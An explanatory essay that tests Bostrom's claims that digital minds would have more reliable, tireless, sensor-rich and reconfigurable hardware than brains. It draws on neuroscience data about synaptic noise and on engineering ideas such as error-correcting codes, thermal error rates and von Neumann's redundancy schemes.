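# Reliability, fatigue, sensors and reconfigurable hardware: would digital minds have better hardware than brains?

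## What is claimed about the hardware of digital minds?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, which is a hypothetical software emulation of a particular human brain, or an artificial intelligence whose designers did not follow the brain in detail. Writers on the future of AI have long asked what such a mind could do better than a human. When they discuss advantages in hardware, the physical parts that a mind runs on, they mostly discuss speed and size. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a handful of lesser advantages in six sentences. He wrote that a computer's parts are more reliable than a brain's and do not tire or decay as a brain does. He added that a machine could take in data from millions of sensors, and that its circuits might be reconfigurable to suit the task.

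### Neurons, transistors and weights

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and adds up their effects as a voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, down its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences the next. A spike that arrives at a synapse may make it release a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in that strength. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each.

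A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage at one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, a circuit that computes one simple function of its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each 0 or 1 is a bit, which a chip usually represents as a low or high voltage. A processor contains a great many gates, and the same gates can add up a payroll and then draw a picture, because a program stored in memory as bits controls what they do.

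An artificial neural network is one such program. Its units take their name from neurons, but there need be no part of the chip that corresponds to a unit. Each unit is a small calculation,

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are incoming numbers, b is a constant and f is some simple function. The w's are the weights, which play roughly the role that synaptic strengths play in a brain. Training adjusts them, and developers usually freeze them afterwards. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, computes from a stretch of text what is likely to come next. The text it has before it, including whatever it has produced so far, is its context. With frozen weights, anything the model picks up in the course of a task has to come from the context.

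Brains don't separate hardware from software as cleanly as computers do. One can replace a computer's chip and keep the program, but a synapse is both a physical part and a piece of stored memory, and nobody can extract the "program" from one brain and run it in another. The question of which abilities a mind owes to its hardware therefore has a fairly precise meaning for a machine but only a rough one for a brain.

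### Bostrom's four claims

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the whole passage, which closes the book's chapter on the forms that superintelligence could take. It lists ten advantages, five of hardware and then five of software. The first four hardware entries make specific comparisons. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at some two billion cycles a second. Axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. The skull limits the number of neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, and a machine's could be larger. The fifth entry, "Reliability, lifespan, sensors, etc.", covers miscellaneous hardware advantages. The software advantages are that digital minds are easier to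 edit and to copy, that copies can share goals and memories, and that designers can give digital minds new mental modules.

The fifth entry contains four claims that have little to do with one another:

1. Neurons are less reliable than transistors. Noisy parts force a brain to use several elements to encode a single bit, so a digital brain "might derive some efficiency gains" from parts that are reliable and precise.
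2. Brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay permanently after a few decades of subjective time. Microprocessors do neither.
3. Adding millions of sensors could increase the flow of data into a machine intelligence.
4. Depending on the technology, a machine might have reconfigurable hardware that its designers, or the machine itself, could optimise as its tasks change. Much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth or changes only slowly, though the details of its synaptic connections can change within days.

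Some of the claims are worded much more strongly than others. The first compares the parts without qualification, but concludes only that there might be *some* gain in efficiency. It does not imply that a mind with quieter parts would be cleverer. Bostrom had already used the underlying idea for another purpose in the 1998 paper, which estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, by about 100 signals a second and by 5 bits a signal. This comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He then argued that the true figure might be far lower, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. In support, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and arrived at 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, a thousand times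 less. That thousandfold difference does not measure the effect of noise alone, because it combines redundancy with every other saving that a programmer can make by computing the retina's result in a different way.

The second claim has no hedge, though it needs one more than the others do. It compares a whole organ that thinks with a component that does not. Microprocessors do not get tired, but it does not follow that a mind running on them never would. The phrase "subjective time" also matters, because an upload running at ten times human speed would live through fifty years of experience in five calendar years. Any decay that came with experience, rather than with the ageing of tissue, would therefore appear after fewer calendar years.

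Bostrom claims only that digital minds could take in more sensor data, and leaves open what they would do with it. In 1998 he already considered sensory input the easy part of building a brain-like AI, because the cameras, microphones and touch sensors of the day could supply a rich stream of it. He thought finding the right initial structure for the network was a more serious problem. The fourth claim, about reconfigurable hardware, is the most guarded, with a condition, a "might" and a concession that brains also rewire themselves.

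Bostrom's argument depends little on this entry. In an endnote to the list, he says the argument is disjunctive, meaning that it succeeds even if some of the advantages are illusory, provided that one of the others is large enough. If all four claims were refuted, speed, scale and copying would still support his conclusion about superintelligence. Others have since repeated the claims. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes the entry as saying that machines could be more reliable, long-lasting, flexible and well suited to their environment. It gives prolonging life indefinitely by replacing worn parts as an example of a change that would be transformative by itself. More recently, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement on the website If Anyone Builds It to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, described minds that never need to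 sleep or eat as something the laws of physics permit. This is only a claim that such minds could exist.

### Uploads are a special case

In his fifth entry, Bostrom refers to "machine intelligences" and "a digital brain" without separating uploads from other AI. He does separate them elsewhere in the list, where he notes that the first emulated brains would not be able to swap memories easily. The distinction matters at least as much for fatigue and noise as for swapping memories.

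*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

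The diary model might well also write that it was exhausted, because the diarist often did, though nothing in it had run down. In an emulation, the same complaint could be accurate. If fatigue arises from brain processes that the emulation copies, the upload will tire even though its chip does not, and its performance will drop as the original's would. Uploads may inherit other human limits in the same way, and which ones will depend on the level of detail. The minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation includes full plasticity (the growth and pruning of connections) and the interacting chemical systems that modulate the activity of neurons. A modeller who leaves these out to remove an unwanted limit may no longer have an emulation.

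All this remains hypothetical for humans. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is, according to the same report, about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The most advanced case is the fruit fly. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The brain model behind it dates from 2024. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, sets out how little of that model comes from measurement. Each model neuron accumulates current, some of which leaks away, fires at a threshold and resets.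 The wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from a real fly. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits comes from another model's prediction, and every neuron in the brain has the same threshold and the same time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault was blunter about the wave of fly-brain demonstrations that followed later in the year: "we have not uploaded flies", wrote Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

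Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's work on a long report about emulation, calls it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within the next few years. Since none does yet, claims about uploads have to be inferred from how brains work, while claims about other AI can be based on existing machines.

### Hardware or motivation?

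Two years before Bostrom's book, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covered much of the same ground but divided it differently. In the section on hardware, Sotala starts from the minimum equipment that would give a digital mind about the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts any resources beyond that as a hardware advantage. The section covers only these extra resources and does not mention reliable parts, wear or reconfigurable circuits.

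Sotala's survey does cover fatigue, but under the advantages of self-improvement, where he groups it with procrastination, boredom and burnout as a problem of motivation systems that could be modified. His remedies for uploads are copying and editing, and he suggests that an AI might not need boredom built into it at all. He places new senses under the design of mental modules because a sense needs processing as well as a detector, a point that bears directly on Bostrom's third claim. Vision, for example, has to recognise a blue object as blue even when a change of lighting alters the light that reaches the eye. Extracting such constant features takes machinery designed for the purpose, which is harder to provide than the sensors. Bostrom also separates the two, listing sensors under hardware and new "modalities" under software.

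The two writers credited tirelessness to different causes, and both had a point. A mind that works all night needs both a chip that can run all night and a program that doesn't slow down. When a benefit depends on both, it seems best to credit the hardware only with what it contributes once the program is given. By this standard, tirelessness is partly a hardware advantage for an AI whose program has nothing like fatigue, but a faithful upload may not have this advantage until somebody edits out its fatigue.

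### What would count as an advantage

A physical difference between brains and chips is an advantage only if it lets the machine do the same work with fewer resources, such as energy, parts or time, or do work that a brain cannot do at all. In an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) commentary on the survey, the commentator interprets the section on processing power in much this way, though without being sure that this was the intended point: an AI might do what a human mind does with less computing, or do more with the same amount. The saving is not automatic. Sotala cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a second for running an upload in real time, compared with 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ for an AI free to use any method that works. An upload could therefore have far better parts than a brain and still need a great deal of computing to do one person's thinking.

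The benefit also has to survive at the level of the whole system, and this is where comparisons of single parts tend to mislead. Sotala gives a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, that shows how a large gain in one place can shrink. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

By Amdahl's law, if 90 per cent of a program can be split across a thousand processors, the program runs a little under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The law is about speed, but the parts of a system that have not improved also limit what it gains from better reliability or more sensor data.

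Simulating a neuron also takes many transistors. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain simulation needs between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations a second for each neuron, and each operation itself involves many transistors. Even if a single transistor is far more dependable than a neuron, that doesn't establish how dependable the simulated neuron is or what it costs. The same estimate illustrates how the bottleneck can move from arithmetic to memory. One current graphics processor could do the arithmetic for the whole mouse brain fast enough, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has 288 gigabytes.

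The test can also be made too easy by counting a mind's indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5* takes the distinction between direct and indirect reach from Bostrom's chapter. A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it stands, while its indirect reach includes whatever it could do after inventing something better. Very different kinds of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. If indirect reach counted, almost any small benefit would be decisive, because a slightly more efficient mind might design a vastly better one. The four claims are about direct reach, meaning what reliable parts, freedom from wear, more sensors or changeable circuits would do for the mind that has them.

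## How noisy are neurons, and why are transistors less so?

Bostrom's first claim is about noise, which is variation in a signal that carries no information about what the signal represents. Neurons and transistors are both noisy, from much the same physical causes, and differ mainly in what happens to the noise afterwards. A flash of light is a convenient example because its signal passes through every kind of noisy stage on the way from the eye to the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that first receives it.

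### From a photon to a spike

Some noise is already present in the signals that reach the senses. Photons from a steady lamp arrive at random moments, so their number varies from one interval to the next. If a receptor in the eye catches n photons on average, the count typically varies by about √n. That is 100 photons, or 1 per cent, when the average is 10,000, but 10 photons, or 10 per cent, when the average is 100. The molecules we smell also arrive at random. Better hardware can't remove this noise, since a camera under the same lamp receives the same uneven stream. According to *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, many sense organs already work close to the physical limit, so they should add little to the variation that experimenters see in the brain.

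Ion channels also add noise. These are protein pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, and neurons use them to produce voltages and spikes. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that heat makes each channel switch between open and closed at random. The membrane's voltage only changes how likely a channel is to be open. If 100 channels each have an even chance of being open, about 50 will be, give or take 5. With 10,000 channels, about 5,000 will be, give or take 50, so the relative variation is a tenth as large. The smallest parts of a neuron are therefore the most affected, because they have fewer channels.

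Experimenters can test a neuron's spike-making machinery without its synapses by injecting a fluctuating current directly into the cell in a dish. When they repeat the same current, the neuron fires at the same moments to within a millisecond or less. This suggests that channel noise is modest, and *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks it second, behind noise from synapses. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* attributes a larger role to channel noise. It reports that background input leaves channels in altered states for a while after the input stops, and that this after-effect alone accounted for about half of the timing precision lost to background noise.

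### Synapses that do not transmit

When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle, a small packet of neurotransmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. According to Aggarwal, Negrean and colleagues (2025), in *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates*, one spike typically releases one vesicle or none, and a release frees a few thousand molecules of glutamate, the usual excitatory transmitter. Kappel and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Synapses learn to utilize stochastic pre-synaptic release*, put the typical release probability, the chance that an arriving spike triggers a release, at around 50 per cent, though individual synapses differ widely. *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* gives a range of 20 to 70 per cent for neurons in the hippocampus, a region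 important for memory.

Two connected neurons often share several release sites, so a connection can be more dependable than any one site. If N sites each release with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that all of them fail at once is

F = (1 − p)ᴺ.

Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, measured both quantities in slices of mouse brain by stimulating one neuron and recording from a connected neighbour. In the prefrontal cortex, which serves higher functions such as planning, the median release probability per site was 0.50 and a connection had about two sites. The formula predicts failure on roughly a quarter of spikes, and the connections actually failed on 16 per cent. In the cortex that receives touch, the probability was 0.66 and a connection had about eight sites. The formula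 predicts one or two failures in ten thousand spikes, and the median connection did not fail during the recordings. The same type of neuron thus makes much more reliable connections in the touch cortex than in the prefrontal cortex, mostly because those connections have more sites.

Measurements in brain slices may overstate how reliable synapses are, however. The 2010 review *The low synaptic release probability in vivo* argued from indirect evidence that the probability of release is much lower in living animals than the slice average of up to 0.5. A synapse that releases readily should use up its stock of ready vesicles, so that a second spike soon after the first has a weaker effect. In living animals, the size of the response depends rather little on what came just before, which suggests that the stock has hardly fallen. One likely reason for the difference is that experimenters often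 bathe slices in fluid with 2 or more millimoles of calcium per litre, while fluid in the living brain contains 1 to 1.3, as *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* notes.

Other estimates are lower. Kappel and Tetzlaff cite values as low as 20 per cent in living animals, and *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* gives about 15 per cent for a typical synapse in the forebrain. Some neurons in a dish release just as rarely. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from cultured hippocampal neurons and from the neocortex showing that connections with as many as ten sites could fail 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for p gives roughly 0.1.

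The low estimates for living animals are still uncertain. Bornschein and colleagues found similar release probabilities in their two regions, even though a second spike had a stronger effect than the first in one region and a weaker effect in the other. The influence of recent history is therefore an imperfect guide to release probability. A fluorescent protein that lights up when it binds glutamate provides more direct evidence. *Glutamate indicators with improved activation kinetics and localization for imaging synaptic transmission* reports that the protein detected release after 70 per cent of spikes in lightly anaesthetised mice, and most of the misses were probably real failures. The figure comes from six boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form. That is too few to estimate the average over a whole cortex, but it does show that some synapses in a living brain release glutamate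 after far more than 20 per cent of spikes.

The connection that matters most for the flash of light runs from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the visual cortex. In *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo*, Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019) recorded from both ends of 36 such connections in living cats. On average, 37 per cent of the thalamic spikes produced no detectable response in the cortical cell, with a range from 7 to 56 per cent. The failure rate for transmitter release may be lower, because an inhibitory signal arriving at the same moment could cancel a response. Response size also varied greatly from spike to spike, with a standard deviation 1.2 times the mean, but this fell to 0.18 times the mean when the researchers left out the spikes with no detectable response.

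Even when a vesicle releases its contents, the receiving cell's response varies. In a computer model from *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* (Freche, Pannasch and colleagues, 2011), a vesicle that emptied at the centre of the synapse opened about 23 of the 130 receptors opposite, while one that emptied at the edge opened about 11.

### How much of the variation is noise?

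When experimenters show an animal the same picture many times, a neuron in its visual cortex fires a different number of spikes each time. The usual measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike counts divided by their mean. Spikes that occur at random around a fixed average rate form a Poisson process, which has a Fano factor of 1. A Poisson neuron averaging ten spikes per showing would vary by about three spikes. Cortical neurons often have Fano factors near or above 1. *Dynamical patterns underlying response properties of cortical circuits* explains that a value above 1 means the underlying firing rate is changing as well.

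Such a change in rate need not be noise. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, analysed recordings from 25 mice that watched the same 30-second film repeatedly. The animals' brains switched between three patterns of electrical rhythm, each lasting about a second and a half on average, and these patterns correlated with pupil size and movements of the face and body. The main influence on a neuron's firing could switch within seconds among the film, the animal's behaviour and its internal state. An experimenter who tracked only the film would count the effects of behaviour and internal state as noise. Many neurons also share much of the variation. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, largely explained this shared variation with two quantities that rise and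 fall across the whole population, one multiplying each neuron's response to the stimulus and the other adding to it.

The Fano factor also depends on the stimulus. In *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* (2026), Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and colleagues found that in anaesthetised macaques, a pattern that just filled the patch of the scene to which a neuron responds lowered its Fano factor by 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the layer of cortex. Spike counts can be far steadier when the animal controls its own input. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from mice that felt for objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to touch varied less than a Poisson process would, and often as little as mathematically possible for their average spike count. Spikes come in whole numbers,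 so a neuron that averages half a spike per touch varies least when it fires once on half the touches and not at all on the rest.

Ordinary circuit behaviour can also amplify a little noise into a lot of variation. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, found that membrane voltage varied much less from trial to trial than firing rate did. This is because a neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold, so a small change in a voltage just below the threshold can produce several spikes instead of none. Networks can also amplify noise through chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two runs of the same system no longer resemble each other. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, switched individual noise sources on and off in a simulated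 piece of cortex, which is impossible in real cortex. Any source, however small, eventually made the runs diverge to about the same extent, and synaptic noise largely determined how fast. Strong input from the thalamus could still produce reliably timed spikes, though some variation in timing remained.

Bostrom's claim depends only on the part of this variation that comes from unreliable components. A digital copy of the same network would keep the threshold, the chaos and the shifts in internal state. It could repeat a run exactly from the same starting point and input, but it would be just as sensitive to small differences in either. Random release at synapses is a real source of noise, and probably the largest, but judging by spike counts alone would greatly overstate it.

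### How a digital circuit gets rid of noise

The voltages inside a chip are noisy too. Heat jostles the electrons, neighbouring wires disturb one another, and the power supply dips when many gates switch at once. A digital circuit tolerates this noise because it treats each voltage as only a 0 or a 1. In a chip that runs on one volt, for example, anything below 0.3 volts might count as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1, and no settled signal should fall in between. The designer makes every gate produce outputs well inside these ranges, say below 0.1 or above 0.9, so that noise of up to 0.2 volts on the wire to the next gate makes no difference.

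Each gate also restores the signal. Its output changes steeply as the input crosses the gap between 0 and 1 and hardly at all elsewhere, so a somewhat degraded 1 at the input still gives a clean output. A signal can therefore pass through a million gates without getting worse. But in a chain of analogue amplifiers, each stage passes on the noise from earlier stages and adds its own. The visual system seems to behave partly like such a chain. Recordings at three successive stages found the steadiest responses in the retina and the most variable in the cortex, and *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* links this pattern to noise accumulating at the synapses. Neurons also restore signals to some extent, because a spike is all or nothing and the axon regenerates it along the way, but the synapse at the end turns it back into a response of variable size.

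Digital chips use a clock to keep small variations in timing from affecting results. Signals take different times to pass through a block of gates, so some wires briefly carry wrong values during a calculation. Storage elements at the end of the block record the result only at the next tick of the clock, when the voltages should have settled. In Bornschein and colleagues' slices, which had no clock to correct for such variations, the delay at a synapse varied by 0.2 to 0.6 milliseconds from one spike to the next.

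Restoration fails if a disturbance is large enough to push a voltage across the gap, because the next gate then restores it to the wrong value. Memory is especially vulnerable, since a flipped bit may stay there for a long time before it is read. Error-correcting codes protect memory by storing extra check bits. In the code devised by the mathematician Richard Hamming, three check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 protect four data bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. Check 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes, and adding the numbers of the failed checks gives the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6. Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect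 any two.

Some of these flips come from radiation. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes an atom in the chip can release enough charge to change a stored bit. For the unprotected fast memory inside processors of the 2000s, engineers estimated up to roughly a thousand flips per megabit per billion hours. At that rate, 100 megabytes would have a flip about every fifty days. For main memory, Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, counted errors in Google's servers over two and a half years and found 25,000 to 70,000 per megabit per billion hours. The average is misleading because only about 8 per cent of memory modules had any error in a given year. The researchers attributed most errors to permanent defects that caused repeated errors, and a minority to passing events such as particle strikes.

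### What reliability costs in energy

To hold a bit, a device needs two stable states with an energy barrier between them, and heat occasionally pushes it over the barrier. The chance of this at each attempt is about

p = exp(−E/kT),

where E is the height of the barrier, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A barrier of 40 kT gives an error rate of about 4 in 10¹⁸ per attempt.

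Even this small error probability matters, because a chip makes so many attempts. One device that faces a billion a second would flip by accident about once in seven years, so ten billion such devices would produce some forty errors every second. Raising the barrier by half, to 60 kT, would reduce the error rate several hundred millionfold, to about one error every four months across all the devices. Rearranging the formula gives E = kT ln(1/p), so each further tenfold reduction in errors takes only another 2.3 kT.

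The physicist Rolf Landauer derived a lower theoretical minimum, kT ln 2 or about 0.7 kT, for the heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. A barrier of only that height would be useless for storage, since the formula puts its error rate at one half. Real chips are far above both figures. A circuit node with a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad, charged to 0.7 volts, holds about 6,000 kT, and driving the wires between gates takes considerably more. Ordinary chips turn this energy into heat at nearly every switch. Designers would like to lower the voltage, because halving it cuts the stored energy to a quarter, but it also halves the margin for noise.

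An ion channel is near the other end of the scale. If heat jostles it a billion times a second and it changes state about once a millisecond, the same formula implies a barrier of roughly 14 kT. The channel has to change state easily to do its job, so it cannot be as stable as a memory bit.

### Comparing a synapse with a gate

These error rates make it tempting to say that a synapse fails half the time and a gate almost never, and to divide one number by the other. The result would mean very little, because the two failures are different events. A gate that gives a 0 instead of a 1 has given a wrong answer, and in the wrong place a single wrong bit can turn a small number into an enormous one or send a program to the wrong instruction. A synapse that doesn't release has left one term out of a sum. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired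 Learning Machines*, model it by adding a random switch, ξ, to each term of the weighted sum that an artificial unit computes:

u = ξ₁w₁z₁ + ξ₂w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the activities of the sending neurons. Each ξ is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. As long as no single term dominates, losing a few of them shifts the total without making nonsense of it. Engineers even do this on purpose: a training method called DropConnect deletes random connections from an artificial network while it learns, on chips that would have transmitted every one of them.

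The transistor itself is noisier than the comparison suggests. In the amplifier behind a camera's sensor, the exact voltage matters and nothing restores it, so transistor noise shows up in the picture. Kappel and Tetzlaff point out that neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and often use transistors in this analogue way, also have unreliable synapses. Some newer memory devices behave so randomly that Neftci and colleagues suggest using them as ready-made unreliable synapses.

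The reliability therefore comes from using transistors digitally, which takes a lot of them. Two analogue currents add up where their wires meet, much as a neuron's inputs add up on its membrane. A standard digital circuit needs about two hundred transistors to add two eight-bit numbers, but it gives the same answer every time.

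## How much redundancy does noise force on a brain?

Neurons, unlike digital gates, only partly restore their signals, so a brain needs another way to get reliable results from unreliable cells. The usual candidate is redundancy, which means using more parts than a noiseless system would need. Bostrom assumes this in his first claim, where he writes that noise makes a brain use several elements for a single bit. The number needed depends on how often each element is wrong, how much accuracy the brain needs, and most of all whether the elements go wrong together.

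### Voting and adding up

If a part gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10 per cent of the time, taking the majority answer of three such parts reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent, provided they err independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two parts err. Exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and all three err with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. With five parts the error rate falls to about 0.9 per cent, and with 23 it falls below one in a million. Less reliable parts require much more redundancy. If each part errs 40 per cent of the time, it takes about 130 of them to bring the majority's error rate down to 1 per cent.

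Something also has to count the votes, and the counter may be as unreliable as the voters. If three voters each err with probability p and the counter gives the wrong output with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

When the voters and the counter each err 10 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong about 12 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single voter. Sun (2025) plots the formula for this error rate in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* and finds that voting with such a counter helps only if the voters err more than about 15 per cent of the time.

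Adding up neurons' spikes is more reliable than taking a vote among them, because a spike count is graded rather than yes-or-no. Suppose a neuron fires at random, averaging 10 spikes a second for one stimulus and 15 for another. A guess based on one second of its spikes will be wrong about 24 per cent of the time. A majority vote among eleven such neurons is still wrong nearly 3 per cent of the time, whereas adding up the spikes of only ten lowers the error to about 1 per cent. Reaching the same accuracy in a tenth of a second takes a hundred neurons, because each fires only one or two spikes in that time, if any.

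So far the errors have been independent. For real neurons one has to allow for the noise correlation, r, which measures how far two neurons stray from their averages together when the stimulus stays the same. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. If N neurons each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is

s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

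The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N, so averaging can't bring the variance below rs². The table gives the number of independent neurons that would reduce the variance as much as a correlated pool.

| Neurons in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

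With a correlation of 0.1, no number of neurons does better than ten independent ones. If the neurons in the spike-counting example had that correlation, even a very large pool would still err about 1 per cent of the time. This partly supports Bostrom's claim and partly counts against it. Noise gives a brain a reason to use several neurons instead of one, but hardly any reason to use ten thousand instead of a hundred if the noise is shared to this degree.

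### Von Neumann's reliable machine

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how large a machine must be if every part can fail, including the parts that check the others. The classic treatment is von Neumann (1952), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. It begins with the three-way vote above. Von Neumann triplicates a circuit, takes a majority, triplicates the result and so on. If the majority gate errs more than one time in six, the error rate climbs towards one half with each round, and the output eventually has nothing to do with the input. Below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above the gate's own. For instance, gates that err 8 per cent of the time can hold the error at about 10 per cent indefinitely.

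That limit applies when the three inputs ought to agree. A computation also has to combine signals that are supposed to differ, and then the input errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing with voting. This lowered the tolerable error rate to 0.73 per cent, and every further step roughly tripled the hardware needed. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe.

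His second design needed much less hardware. He replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires, and every gate with N gates that each take one wire from each incoming bundle. A bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active, and no if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Errors can build up with each operation. If 3 per cent of the wires are wrong in each of two incoming bundles, about 6 per cent may be wrong in the outgoing one. Each operation therefore ends with a restoring stage, two more layers of gates that bring a mostly active bundle closer to fully active and a mostly silent one closer to silent. The design randomly shuffles the wires between layers so that wires with a common error don't meet at the same gate. Otherwise, errors could reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

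This design works for gates that err less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. Von Neumann calculated its performance for an error rate of 0.5 per cent. With 1,000 wires to a bundle, an operation fails almost 3 per cent of the time. With 10,000 it fails a few times in ten billion, and with 20,000 less than once in 10¹⁸. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. For the brain, he assumed 10¹³ working units, each active ten times a second. To go 10,000 years without a serious error, it would need bundles of 23,000 to 28,000 wires. Allowing one serious error every six months would reduce that only to about 19,000, because a modest increase in bundle size makes failures far rarer.

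Von Neumann thought his scheme followed the habits of mathematical logic too closely to describe a nervous system well, since the rate of pulses in a nerve fibre seems to convey a quantity. If brains did follow the scheme, tens of thousands of cells would do the work of one perfect switch, which would strongly support Bostrom. But von Neumann also pointed out that a signal may cross only about ten synapses on its way from a sense organ to a muscle. His scheme needs enormous bundles because it requires near-perfection at every step of very long calculations. A chain of ten steps that can tolerate an occasional mistake needs far less redundancy.

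The scheme also requires unrealistically reliable cells. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. An error rate of half a per cent is far below the 24 per cent of the spike-counting neuron above.

A bundle's redundancy, measured in elements per bit, depends on how one reads it. Von Neumann considered treating the fraction of active wires as a continuous quantity instead of a yes or no. The random error in that fraction is then around 1/√N, a little under 1 per cent for 20,000 wires. Read this way, a bundle could carry perhaps fifty distinguishable levels, or between five and six bits, whereas a yes-or-no reading gives one bit that is almost never wrong.

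### How much is unavoidable?

Von Neumann's designs show what is sufficient. Later mathematicians asked what any design must pay. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, proved a minimum for the extra depth of a noisy circuit, meaning the number of gates in a row, and a maximum for the noise it can survive. Sun sets out the reasoning step by step. A gate that flips its output with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that its inputs carry about an original signal. Over a long chain such losses multiply until nothing is left. A gate with k inputs can make up for this by collecting the signal along k paths, but only if k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1. Reliable computation on a large scale therefore requires

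ε < ½(1 − 1/√k).

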